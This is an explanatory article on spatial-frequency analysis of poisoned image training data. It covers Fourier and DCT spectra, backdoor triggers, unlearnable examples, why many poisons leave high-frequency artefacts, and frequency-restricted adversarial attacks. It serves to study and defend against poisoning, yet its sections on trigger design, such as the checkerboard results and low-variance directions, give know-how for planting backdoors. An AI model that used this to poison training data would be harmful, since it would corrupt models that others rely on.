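# Frequency-domain detection and filtering of poisoned training data

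## What are spatial frequencies, and what is poisoned training data?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the examples used to train a machine-learning model. Much of the research on it concerns image classifiers, which learn from photographs paired with labels such as "cat" or "stop sign" and then label new photographs. The training sets contain thousands or millions of photographs, often taken from the web or supplied by unvetted contributors. An attacker who alters some of these photographs or their labels can change what the model learns. One kind of attack teaches the model a hidden rule, so that it gives any picture with a certain mark the label the attacker wants. Another kind leaves the model unable to recognise ordinary pictures.

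Many of these alterations are too faint for a person to notice. Some defences therefore treat each image as a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. Ordinary photographs have a fairly regular mixture of the two, and an alteration can change that mixture even when it barely changes how the picture looks. The defences calculate the weight of each wave, called a Fourier, cosine or wavelet coefficient depending on the scheme, and use these weights to flag suspect images, filter images before training, or change the training itself.

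### An image as a sum of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image is three such grids, which can be analysed separately. Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across the image. It is low for a clear sky or the broad shape of a large object, and high for gravel, hair, sharp edges and noise. A common unit is cycles per picture, the number of complete light-and-dark waves that fit across the image. Each cycle needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark, so an image 256 pixels wide can hold at most 128 cycles. Images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark dataset with ten classes of object, are 32 pixels wide and can hold at most 16.

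The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform (DFT) finds the weight of each wave. For an image $f$ with $M$ rows and $N$ columns,

$$F[u,v] = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} f[m,n]\; e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}.$$

Here $f[m,n]$ is the brightness at row $m$ and column $n$, and $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of cycles down and across the image. Each coefficient $F[u,v]$ is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its angle, called the phase, gives the position of the crests. Adding up all the waves, each weighted by its coefficient, returns the original image exactly. The placement of the factor $1/MN$ is a convention. The lecture notes *2D Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT)* place it as above, which makes the zero-frequency coefficient $F[0,0]$ equal to the mean brightness.

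A row of eight pixels with the values 100, 110, 100, 110, 100, 110, 100, 110 is short enough to transform by hand. The values sum to 840, so the zero-frequency coefficient is 840/8 = 105. The wave with four cycles across the row is +1 at the first pixel, −1 at the second, and so on, so its coefficient is (100 − 110 + 100 − 110 + …)/8 = −40/8 = −5. The other six coefficients are zero because the row contains only a constant and this alternation. Subtracting 5 from 105 at the odd-numbered pixels and adding 5 to 105 at the even-numbered ones rebuilds the row. The row would look plain grey on a screen, but in the transform the alternation appears in a single coefficient, at the highest frequency that eight pixels can hold.

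Squaring the magnitudes gives the power spectrum, $|F[u,v]|^2$, which keeps the strength of each wave and discards its phase. If the row began with 110 instead of 100, the coefficient −5 would become +5, but the power spectrum would not change.

Parseval's theorem states that the transform preserves energy, meaning the sum of squares. With the factor $1/MN$ in the forward transform it reads

$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m,n} f[m,n]^2 = \sum_{u,v} |F[u,v]|^2.$$

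For the eight pixels, the average squared brightness is (100² + 110²)/2 = 11,050, and the squared coefficients, 105² + 5², add up to the same number. The transform is also linear, so the coefficients of an altered image are those of the original plus those of the alteration. An attacker can therefore move the energy of an alteration from one frequency to another, but can reduce the total only by making the alteration smaller. The alteration may still be hard to spot, because its coefficients are added to those of the original picture.

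Filtering means changing some coefficients and transforming back. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) defines a low-pass filter of bandwidth $B$ as one that keeps the coefficients in a square of width $B$ around the lowest frequency and sets the rest to zero. Blurring is similar but has a more gradual cut-off. A low-pass filter that removes the fastest wave from the eight-pixel row leaves every pixel at 105.

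### The discrete cosine transform

Many detectors use the discrete cosine transform (DCT) instead. It works with cosines only, so every coefficient is an ordinary real number. For an image of $N$ by $N$ pixels,

$$D[u,v] = w(u)\,w(v)\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} f[m,n]\cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)u}{2N}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)v}{2N},$$

where $w(0)=\sqrt{1/N}$ and $w(k)=\sqrt{2/N}$ for every other $k$. These weights, which the course notes *Discrete Cosine Transform (DCT)* give, make the sum of squared coefficients equal to the sum of squared pixel values. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, apply the same version of the transform, type II, to whole images; JPEG compression applies it to blocks of eight by eight pixels. The weights printed in their appendix are half as large in each direction. That divides every coefficient by four and leaves the shape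 of the spectrum alone, but it matters to anyone who copies the formula and then checks it against Parseval.

The DCT has an advantage over the Fourier transform at image borders. The Fourier transform treats an image as though its right edge joined its left edge, so a picture that is bright on one side and dark on the other gets an artificial jump in brightness, which adds high-frequency energy. The DCT avoids this jump by treating the image as though it continued in mirror image past each edge.

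The two transforms can represent the same simple pattern differently, though. The alternation in the eight-pixel row is a single Fourier wave, but it is not one of the DCT's cosines. The DCT of that row has a constant term of about 297 and four other non-zero coefficients, roughly −2.5, −3.0, −4.5 and −12.8, at frequencies 1, 3, 5 and 7. About 82% of the alternation's energy is at frequency 7, and the rest is at the three lower frequencies. A pattern that appears as a single point in a Fourier plot may therefore be spread over several frequencies in a DCT plot of the same image.

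### How to read a spectrum plot

Papers on this subject often use square heat maps, in two layouts. Plots of the Fourier transform usually put zero frequency in the middle, as Yin and colleagues do. Distance from the centre then gives the frequency, and the angle gives the direction in which the brightness changes. The plot of any real image is symmetric about its centre, so half of it is redundant. DCT plots such as those of Zeng and colleagues put zero frequency at the top left. Horizontal frequency rises to the right and vertical frequency rises downwards, so the finest detail in both directions is at the bottom right. Narrow vertical stripes, whose brightness changes only from left to right, show up near the top right corner.

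Most published plots are averages. The clean CIFAR-10 plot by Zeng and colleagues is the mean of 10,000 images, and the one for PubFig, a collection of photographs of faces, is the mean of 1,000. Averaging removes the peculiarities of individual images and keeps what they share, so an artefact that appears in all of them stands out more than it would in a single image. A bright corner in the mean of 10,000 poisoned images is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a single poisoned image could be identified from the same corner. The colour scale also affects how large differences appear. Zeng and colleagues clipped and rescaled the values in their PubFig plot to make the differences easier to see.

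A pattern confined to a few pixels spreads over many frequencies, and vice versa. The vision scientist David Field illustrated this with two artificial images in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (1987). One held scattered dots covering about 1% of the pixels, and almost all of its Fourier coefficients were non-zero. The other, a sum of ten wave patterns, filled the whole picture, but by his count ten of a possible 65,536 coefficients described it completely.

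### The average spectrum of natural images

Field photographed six scenes around England and Greece, choosing views without buildings or roads. He digitised the photographs at 256 by 256 pixels and corrected for the blur from his lens and film. In all six, the amplitude of the waves fell roughly in proportion to one over the frequency, $1/f$, and power, the square of amplitude, fell roughly as $1/f^2$. Zeng and colleagues give the law as $1/f^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ near 2, which is the exponent for power rather than amplitude.

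In a CIFAR-10 image that followed the law exactly, a wave at 16 cycles per image would have 1/256 of the power of a wave at one cycle. An alteration too weak to notice among the strong low-frequency coefficients can therefore be stronger than the image's own content at high frequencies. Most frequency-based detectors rely on this effect.

It would be wrong to conclude that high frequencies hold next to nothing. There are far more fine waves than broad ones. On the two-dimensional plot, the frequencies between $s$ and $s + ds$ form a ring of area $2\pi s\,ds$, so the energy in one octave, from $f$ to $2f$, is

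$$\int_f^{2f}\frac{k}{s^2}\,2\pi s\,ds = 2\pi k\ln 2,$$

which does not depend on $f$. Each doubling of frequency holds about the same total energy, spread over more and more coefficients. Field gave this as a reason to expect the law: the mixture of coarse and fine contrast should not depend on how far the viewer stands from the scene.

The law describes an average over many images. Field called it a rough average, named a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions, and warned that his six photographs might be a biased sample. Later averages over the large image sets used in machine learning, including those of Yin and colleagues and of Zeng and colleagues, show the same decline towards high frequencies, so the general shape does not depend on his choice of scenes. But an unpoisoned photograph of a lawn may have much more fine detail than the average, and a test that compares single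 images with the average curve can wrongly flag it as poisoned.

"High-frequency" is also a relative term. Yin and colleagues point out that random Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. It counts as high-frequency only because photographs have so little power at the highest frequencies.

The words "spectral" and "frequency" each have a second meaning in this literature. Spectral Signatures, a well-known statistical method for finding poisoned data, uses the singular vectors of a model's internal features and involves no Fourier transform. Some papers use "frequency" to mean function frequency, which is how quickly a model's output changes as its input changes.

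### Kinds of altered training data

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model output the attacker's chosen label whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. The model behaves normally on images without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write a poisoned example as a pair $(T(x;\tau),\,y')$, where $T$ applies a trigger with settings $\tau$ to an image $x$, and $y'$ is the label paired with the result. The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. Zeng and colleagues use a rate of 10%, which they describe as standard in other attack papers. At that rate, 5,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would be altered.

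In a dirty-label backdoor, the label $y'$ is wrong. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that started much of this research, the attacker stamps a small square on pictures of various things and labels them all as the target class. The pictures have nothing in common except the square, so the model learns to associate the square with the target class. Other triggers include a faintly blended second image, a reflection, a slight warping of the whole picture, a pair of glasses, and patterns that a separate network computes for each image.

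A person who looks through the data may notice a dog labelled "aeroplane". A clean-label backdoor avoids that risk by putting the trigger only on images that belong to the target class. However, a model can then learn to recognise aeroplanes from their ordinary features, without relying on the trigger. The label-consistent attack of Turner, Tsipras and Madry, which the survey describes, addresses this by first distorting the images with adversarial perturbations or a generative model, so that their ordinary content is harder to learn from than the trigger.

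Unlearnable examples, also called availability poisons, have no trigger and no target label. Their purpose is to make a model trained on them perform badly on all unaltered images. Every picture keeps its correct label and receives a small perturbation $\delta$, usually a different one for each picture. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, sort the methods for computing $\delta$ into three groups. The most direct searches for perturbations such that a model $f^*$ trained on the altered data has the highest possible error, or loss $\ell$, on clean data:

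$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big[\ell(f^*(x),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad f^*\in\arg\min_f\sum\ell(f(x+\delta),y).$$

Solving this exactly is infeasible for deep networks because each candidate perturbation would require retraining, so practical methods approximate the solution. Error-minimising noise is a simpler method that chooses $\delta$ to minimise the training loss. The reasoning is that a model learns nothing more from an image once its loss on that image is near zero.

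The remaining method uses adversarial perturbations as poison. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed from a model's gradients, that makes the model err. Attackers normally use these perturbations against a model that has already been trained. Adding them to correctly labeled training images also greatly reduces the accuracy of a model trained on those images.

Noise designed to minimise error and noise designed to maximise it do the same damage, and Yu and colleagues found a common cause. They took the perturbations without the pictures, gave each the label of its picture, and fitted a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds of model. It reached between 91.5% and 100% training accuracy on the perturbations from four published attacks, against 49.9% on clean images. The perturbations work as shortcuts because they predict the label so easily that a network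 learns them instead of the content of the pictures. The network then performs poorly on clean test images, which lack them. Yu and colleagues also generated simple separable patterns directly, without optimisation, and these worked as well as the published attacks. The patterns for ImageNet took seconds to generate, where earlier methods needed dozens of hours.

### Who can alter the data, and what the defender can see

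The attacker behind a backdoor may be a stranger who posts images for web crawlers to find, a contributor to a shared dataset, or the supplier of the whole dataset. With unlearnable examples, the moral positions are often reversed. The person who adds the perturbation owns the photographs and wants to keep them out of someone else's model; Yu and colleagues mention a company that gathered more than three billion face images without consent. The "defender" who removes the perturbations may then be using the pictures without permission, even though the mathematics is the same as for cleaning a sabotaged dataset.

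Some attackers don't alter the training images. Instead, they edit a trained model's weights before distributing it, or flip bits in the memory of the machine that runs it. Screening the training set can't detect these attacks, but a trigger still has to appear in an input when the attack takes place, so a detector that examines incoming images may catch it.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Zeng and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the training data, the test data and the target model, but they do not list the detector. An adaptive attacker also knows the detector and designs the poison to evade it, which is a much harder test for the detector.

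The defender may have the training images, the trained model, both, or only the ability to query the model. Frequency analysis requires comparatively little, since the defender can compute a spectrum from an image alone, before any training and without its label. But it usually requires some knowledge of what clean images look like. Zeng and colleagues trained their main detector on clean images similar to those it would later inspect, and when they moved it to a different dataset, they adjusted it using 100 clean images from the new source. Someone who has scraped a dataset from the web may have no such trusted sample.

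### Measures of success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's label:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr_{x}\big[f(T(x;\tau))=y_{\text{target}}\big].$$

A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and keeps clean accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned model. On a test set with ten equal classes, an accurate model with no backdoor still has an attack success rate of about 10% unless the evaluator excludes images that already belong to the target class. Attack success rate does not apply to unlearnable examples, where the attack aims to lower clean accuracy and a defence tries to restore it.

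A detector's detection rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean examples it flags. Papers do not always report both. For the BadNets square on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues report a detection rate of 90.5% and an overall accuracy of 94.1% on a test set that was half clean and half poisoned. Those two numbers imply a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

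That false positive rate is nearly negligible on a half-poisoned test set, but a real training set may contain far less poison. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images carry the trigger, a rate of 1%. At the same detection rates, the detector would flag about 450 of the 500, along with roughly 1,140 of the 49,500 clean images, so about seven in ten flagged images would be clean. Discarding all the flagged images does little harm if the clean ones are a random sample, but more if they are mostly the images with the finest texture. The 50 or so poisoned images that the detector misses may still be enough to plant the backdoor. To find out, the defender has to train a model on the remaining images and measure the attack success rate again.

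## Why do many poisons leave artefacts at high frequencies?

Zeng and colleagues compared the average DCT spectra of clean images with those of images carrying eight kinds of trigger. Every trigger they plotted added energy at high frequencies, in photographs of objects and faces and in two traffic-sign datasets. The designers of most of these triggers wanted to escape human notice, but that does not require high frequencies, because a faint pattern can go unnoticed at any frequency. The excess is partly a by-product of how people make triggers. It can also help the attacker, because a model learns a weak pattern more easily at frequencies where natural images vary little.

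### Adding a trigger adds its spectrum

Because the Fourier transform is linear, the coefficients $F_t$ of a trigger add to the coefficients $F_x$ of the image:

$$F_{x+t}[u,v] = F_x[u,v] + F_t[u,v].$$

Power has an extra term:

$$|F_x+F_t|^2 = |F_x|^2 + |F_t|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Re}\big(F_x\overline{F_t}\big).$$

The last term depends on whether the crests of the image's wave line up with those of the trigger's wave. It can raise or lower the power in a single image, but over thousands of unrelated images it averages to roughly zero, except at zero frequency. The average power spectrum of triggered images is therefore close to the average for clean images plus the trigger's power spectrum.

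The simplest trigger is one bright pixel. If it adds brightness $a$ at row $m_0$ and column $n_0$, only one term of the Fourier sum is non-zero:

$$F_t[u,v] = \frac{a}{MN}\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um_0}{M}+\frac{vn_0}{N}\right)}, \qquad |F_t[u,v]| = \frac{a}{MN}.$$

Changing a single pixel adds the same Fourier magnitude at every frequency, and moving the pixel changes only the phases. In a DCT, the coefficients oscillate across frequencies in a pattern that depends on the pixel's position, but they do not decline towards high frequencies.

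The power of a natural image falls by a factor of about 256 between one cycle per image and 16. A single pixel has the same power at every frequency, so one with a thousandth of the image's power at one cycle has about a quarter of the image's power at 16 cycles.

### Patches, blends and noise

A small patch behaves much like the single pixel. For a white square four pixels wide in an image 32 pixels wide, the power along the horizontal axis of the spectrum falls to zero at 8 cycles and then rises again. At 12 cycles it is about 7.7% of its value at one cycle, whereas the power of a natural image has fallen to 0.7%. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) explains that a few broad waves can approximate a region of similar pixels, but an edge, where brightness changes suddenly, needs fine waves as well.

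Most patches replace pixels instead of adding to them. Zeng and colleagues write the result as $p = T + \text{mask}\times x$, where $T$ is the patch and the mask sets the covered part of the image $x$ to zero. Because the transform is linear, the spectrum of $p$ is the spectrum of the patch plus the spectrum of the image with a hole in it. The change therefore depends on what the patch covers, so a white square on a white wall barely alters the spectrum. A watermark across the picture produces high frequencies in a similar way, because its strokes are largely unrelated to the pixels next to them.

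Their explanation for blending is less convincing. The Blend attack mixes a faint copy of one picture, in their case a Hello Kitty cartoon, into every poisoned image. Zeng and colleagues argue that combining two unrelated images makes neighbouring pixels differ more. But suppose both pictures have the usual natural spectrum $P(f)$, and the attacker gives them weights $1-w$ and $w$. Their average power is then

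$$\big[(1-w)^2+w^2\big]\,P(f),$$

which has the same shape as before. The correlation between neighbouring pixels is also the same. Any excess at high frequencies has to come from something else, such as thin outlines in the cartoon or the clipping of pixel values that are too bright. Blend was also the trigger that their detector most often missed after they moved it from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs and tuned it: it caught 45.67% of the blended images and at least 95.95% of the images with any other trigger.

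They describe another of their triggers, a computed perturbation with a limit on its total squared size, as intrinsically high-frequency. The limit alone doesn't make it so, since faint, broad shading could also satisfy it. But the limit doesn't require neighbouring pixels to change together, and most of the available frequencies are high. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, about 72% of the Fourier coefficients have more than 8 cycles in at least one direction. Noise with a flat spectrum has the same share of its energy in those coefficients, compared with about a fifth for an image that follows the $1/f^2$ law.

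Zeng and colleagues base their explanations for all of these triggers on how each one is built. They did not run experiments that changed one cause at a time.

### Artefacts from image generators

Some attackers use an image generator to make the trigger, for example by giving faces a synthetic smile. Zeng and colleagues examined a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained to make images that a second network classifies as real. They take their explanation of its artefacts from Frank and colleagues, who tested it by experiment.

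A GAN starts with a short list of numbers and enlarges it in stages until it has a full image. Each enlargement creates gaps between pixels that the network has to fill. Suppose a row of 16 pixels contains a wave with 4 cycles. Stretching the row to 32 pixels, with a zero in every gap, adds a false wave with 12 cycles that is as strong as the true one. Copying each pixel into the gap beside it instead reduces the false wave to about 41% of the true wave's amplitude. Smoothing the copied row with a filter with weights 1, 2, 1 reduces this to about 7%, and a filter with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 reduces it to about 1%. Later layers of the network can change these proportions.

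Frank and colleagues trained three versions of StyleGAN, a GAN, on photographs of bedrooms. One version upsampled by copying pixels, and the other two added smoothing filters of different sizes. Larger filters made the average spectrum smoother and the artefacts weaker. They also found grid-like patterns in the spectra of dog pictures generated by several other GANs, so the problem was not limited to StyleGAN.

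Newer generators can have the opposite fault, too little power at high frequencies. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, studied DeCo, a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step. They fitted the law $1/f^{\alpha}$ to 30,000 of its images and found an exponent of 2.59, against about 2.19 for real photographs. If the two curves meet at one cycle per image, the generated pictures have only about a third of the real power at 16 cycles. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns back into pixels. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) traces a loss of fine detail to that decoder, which processes the whole picture even when the user edits only a small part. Ordinary photographs suffered the same loss when they were encoded and decoded without any editing.

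The evidence on diffusion models is mixed, however. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which these models often shifted energy towards high frequencies. A trigger made with a generator may therefore have too much fine detail or too little, depending on the model, and a test only for an excess would miss a deficit.

### Why fine patterns are easy to learn

An attacker may also choose high frequencies on purpose. In a clean-label backdoor, the trigger has to compete with the ordinary content of the images. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a fixed pattern that would stand out as much as possible from the normal variation between images.

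The analysis treats each clean image as a vector of pixel values with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each pixel varies and how much pixels vary together. The trigger adds $\alpha\delta$ to an image, where $\delta$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ its strength. Adding the trigger to every image would change the mean to $\mu+\alpha\delta$ without changing the covariance.

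Now give each image a score $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of its pixels. The trigger shifts the average score by $\alpha w^\top\delta$, while the variance of the score is $w^\top\Sigma w$ with or without the trigger. The Fisher discriminant ratio divides the squared shift by the sum of the two variances:

$$J(w)=\frac{\alpha^2\,(w^\top\delta)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(w^\top\delta)^2\le(w^\top\Sigma w)(\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta)$, with equality when $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. The largest possible ratio is therefore

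$$\max_w J(w)=\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

Yang and colleagues use this measure of separability. Because it contains the inverse of the covariance, it is largest for patterns along directions in which clean images vary least.

The link to frequency is clearest for stationary images, whose statistics are the same at every position. If the image also wraps round at its edges, the strengths of different Fourier waves are uncorrelated, and the matrix formula becomes a sum over frequencies:

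$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_{u,v}\frac{|F_\delta[u,v]|^2}{P[u,v]}.$$

The numerator is the power of the trigger pattern, and $P[u,v]$ is the average power of natural images after the mean image is subtracted. If $P$ falls as $1/f^2$, each unit of trigger power adds separability in proportion to $f^2$. In an image 64 pixels wide, a wave at 16 cycles is $16^2=256$ times as separable as a wave of equal amplitude at one cycle. An attacker could therefore give the 16-cycle wave a sixteenth of the amplitude and get the same separability as the one-cycle wave.

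The formula also measures how well a linear test could pick out the triggered images if the defender already knew the pattern. In practice, the defender has to search without knowing the pattern.

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) derived limits on a poisoned model's errors and proved that, for Gaussian data and a trigger of fixed size, the best direction for the attacker is the one in which clean data vary least. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, even a tiny trigger along it can succeed.

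Their evidence from real attacks is weaker. On CIFAR-10, three attacks they tested made larger relative changes in dimensions with low variance. But they calculated these by dividing the change in each dimension by that dimension's standard deviation, so a trigger that changed every dimension equally would show the same tendency.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, tested the effect of the trigger's direction more directly. They trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned, and aligned the trigger with different eigenvectors of the image covariance. The attack worked best when the trigger lay along a direction of low variance. They also proved this for a linear model trained with squared loss, provided the trigger is nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes.

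Flynn and colleagues also found that greater separability does not always mean a stronger attack. The formula grows with $\alpha^2$ without limit, but when they strengthened the trigger in the training images and kept the test trigger fixed, attack success rose to a peak and then fell. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that they have little further effect on the model's weights.

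### The checkerboard and its rivals

Finding the most separable pattern exactly would require the covariance of the training images. Yang and colleagues avoid this with two assumptions. They restrict the trigger to luminance, so that it changes red, green and blue by the same amount. They also assume four-neighbour smoothness, meaning that each pixel tends to resemble the pixels directly above, below, left and right of it. The attacker then looks for values $g_i$ between −1 and 1 that maximise

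$$\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours }i,j}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. No squared difference can exceed 4. A checkerboard of single pixels reaches 4 for every pair of neighbours, so it is the best pattern, along with its negative. The smoothness assumption is close to the $1/f^2$ law for broad waves when $\beta$ is small, because the difference between neighbouring pixels in such a wave is proportional to its frequency.

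The proof covers this simplified objective but does not establish what a network will learn in training, so Yang and colleagues compared eight patterns under matched conditions. For each pattern, they poisoned 20 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, kept the correct labels, limited the change to 10/255 of the brightness range and trained a ResNet-18. The attack success rates are averages over five runs. The middle column of the table gives the share of neighbouring pixels with opposite signs, which determines the smoothness term for patterns made only of +1 and −1.

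| Pattern | Neighbouring pairs with opposite signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of single pixels | All | 95.72% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | Half | 84.01% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | Half | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2 blocks | About half | 33.93% |
| Random +1 and −1, same in all colours | About half | 4.15% |
| Random values from −1 to 1, separate for each colour | Not applicable | 0.64% |
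| Estimated from the training images, luminance only | Not calculated | 93.48% |
| Estimated from the training images, colours free to differ | Not applicable | 10.23% |

A model trained on clean data assigned only 5.20% of checkerboard images to the target class, so the high rate came from the 20 poisoned examples. The random noise has much of its energy at high frequencies too, but it was useless as a trigger, at 0.64%, so high frequency alone is evidently not enough to make a trigger work.

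That noise also has only a third of the checkerboard's power on average and, unlike the checkerboard, varies between colours. The random pattern of +1 and −1 removes both differences and still reached only 4.15%. Its smoothness term is about the same as that of the stripes and the 2×2 blocks, yet their rates ranged from 33.93% to 84.01%. Separability under the four-neighbour assumption cannot explain that gap, nor the gap between vertical and horizontal stripes.

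The regular patterns all did much better than the random ones. One plausible reason is that a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so a single filter can detect a repeating pattern everywhere, whereas the network would have to learn a much larger template to detect fixed random noise. However, Yang and colleagues describe how they drew the random values but not whether they used the same values for all 20 images. If each image had its own noise, the lack of a shared pattern would be enough to explain the failure. The results therefore support using a pattern that is both regular and shared, but don't show how much each property contributes.

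The two patterns estimated from data show another limit of the theory. When the colours were free to differ, the search could choose any pattern the luminance restriction allowed, and many others. It should therefore have found a pattern at least as separable, although it guaranteed only a local optimum. But that pattern reached 10.23%, compared with 93.48% under the restriction. Yang and colleagues had anticipated that colour differences rare in photographs might be statistically distinctive without giving a network a stable cue.

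The result also depends on the network. With the same 20 poisoned images, the checkerboard reached 98.83% on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, but 35.77% on ViT-Small, a transformer. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 provides. ViT-Small was also less accurate on clean images. The attacker also faces a trade-off in pattern size, because the 2×2 blocks were harder for ResNet-18 to learn but survive blurring better than single pixels do.

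## Are adversarial perturbations just high-frequency noise?

Adversarial perturbations are not always high-frequency. Their energy tends to lie at the frequencies where the attacked model is sensitive, which depend on the training images, the architecture and the training method. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 are most vulnerable at high frequencies. Because so many early experiments used that dataset, many researchers came to see all adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise. The question matters for training data because attackers compute many poisons from a model's gradients, as they do adversarial perturbations.

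### The case for high frequencies

People rarely notice adversarial perturbations, so it is natural to assume they are faint, high-frequency noise. Early defences seemed to confirm this, because blurring and JPEG compression both weaken fine detail and both had some success against adversarial images. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) traces the belief to these experiments, most of which used CIFAR-10.

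*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about convolutional networks. It tested them on clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images passed through low-pass filters of increasing width. With the narrowest filters, accuracy was about the same on both, so the perturbation's lowest frequencies did little harm. As the filters let in finer detail, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, while accuracy on the clean images kept rising.

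Such tests show where an attack's energy was concentrated when nothing discouraged the use of high frequencies, but not that the attack required them. Maiya and colleagues add that nobody can run the reverse test fairly, because removing the low frequencies also removes much of what identifies the object, so accuracy would fall with or without an attack.

Yin and colleagues averaged the spectra of adversarial perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found the energy spread roughly evenly over all frequencies, as in Gaussian noise, rather than concentrated at high frequencies.

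### Fourier heat maps

To find out which frequencies a model is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to its test images:

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

Here $X$ is the image and $U_{i,j}$ is the wave at position $(i,j)$ in the spectrum, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1. The number $v$ sets the strength, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. They perturbed each colour channel independently and coloured position $(i,j)$ on a map according to the model's resulting error rate. Repeating this for every wave gives the Fourier heat map.

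The CIFAR-10 heat maps use a wave strength of 4 and 1,000 test images. If each channel receives a wave of that strength, a typical pixel changes by 4/32 of the brightness range, or about 32/255. Attacks on CIFAR-10 usually change each pixel by at most 8/255, so the waves in a heat map are much stronger than an adversarial perturbation.

The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues compared it with a network trained on noisy images and an adversarially trained one, for which adversarial images were computed afresh during training. Both were far more robust at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the very lowest. The same trade-off appeared with random noise confined to a band of frequencies. When the noise was in a square three coefficients wide around zero frequency, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two, but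 it did much worse than both on high-frequency noise.

An ordinary network trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, was also sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. However, the sensitivity map covers only the central 63 by 63 coefficients, which reach 31 cycles per image, while a standard 224-pixel-wide image can hold 112. Many of the errors were therefore at frequencies that other papers call low or middle.

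Yin and colleagues concluded that an attacker who searched the low frequencies should easily find errors there, and that defences such as JPEG compression should therefore fail against a determined attacker. They also found that perturbations against the adversarially trained network had a spectrum like that of natural images, with most energy at low frequencies.

Researchers still use the maps, for instance on a vision transformer in *FastDINOv2* (2025) and on sparse CIFAR-10 networks in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026). But a heat map measures the effect of a single wave that doesn't depend on the image, while a real attacker combines many waves and chooses their phases for each image.

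### Attacks restricted to chosen frequencies

Maiya and colleagues tested that stronger attacker by modifying projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes an image in small steps to increase the model's loss. At each step, their version takes the DCT of the gradient, sets the coefficients outside a chosen band to zero, and transforms back:

$$\text{step}=\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\Big(D^{-1}\big(M\odot D(\nabla_x \mathcal L)\big)\Big).$$

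Here $D$ is the DCT, $\nabla_x\mathcal L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The mask $M$ is 1 at the chosen frequencies and 0 elsewhere. The image itself keeps all its frequencies, which avoids the problem with filtering experiments.

The restriction is imperfect because taking the sign creates new frequencies. The sign of a smooth wave is a square wave, which has about 19% of its energy at higher frequencies than the original. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this. A second version of the attack limits the total squared size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. It doesn't take the sign, so it stays within the band.

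Maiya and colleagues numbered the 64 frequencies of an eight-by-eight DCT block from coarse to fine and attacked each in turn. Ordinary CIFAR-10 models were most vulnerable at high frequencies, and adversarially trained ones at low frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, the vulnerable frequencies were low to middle under both kinds of training. Changing the architecture, the image size or the type of limit on the perturbation didn't alter the pattern of the gradients, so they attribute the difference to the datasets.

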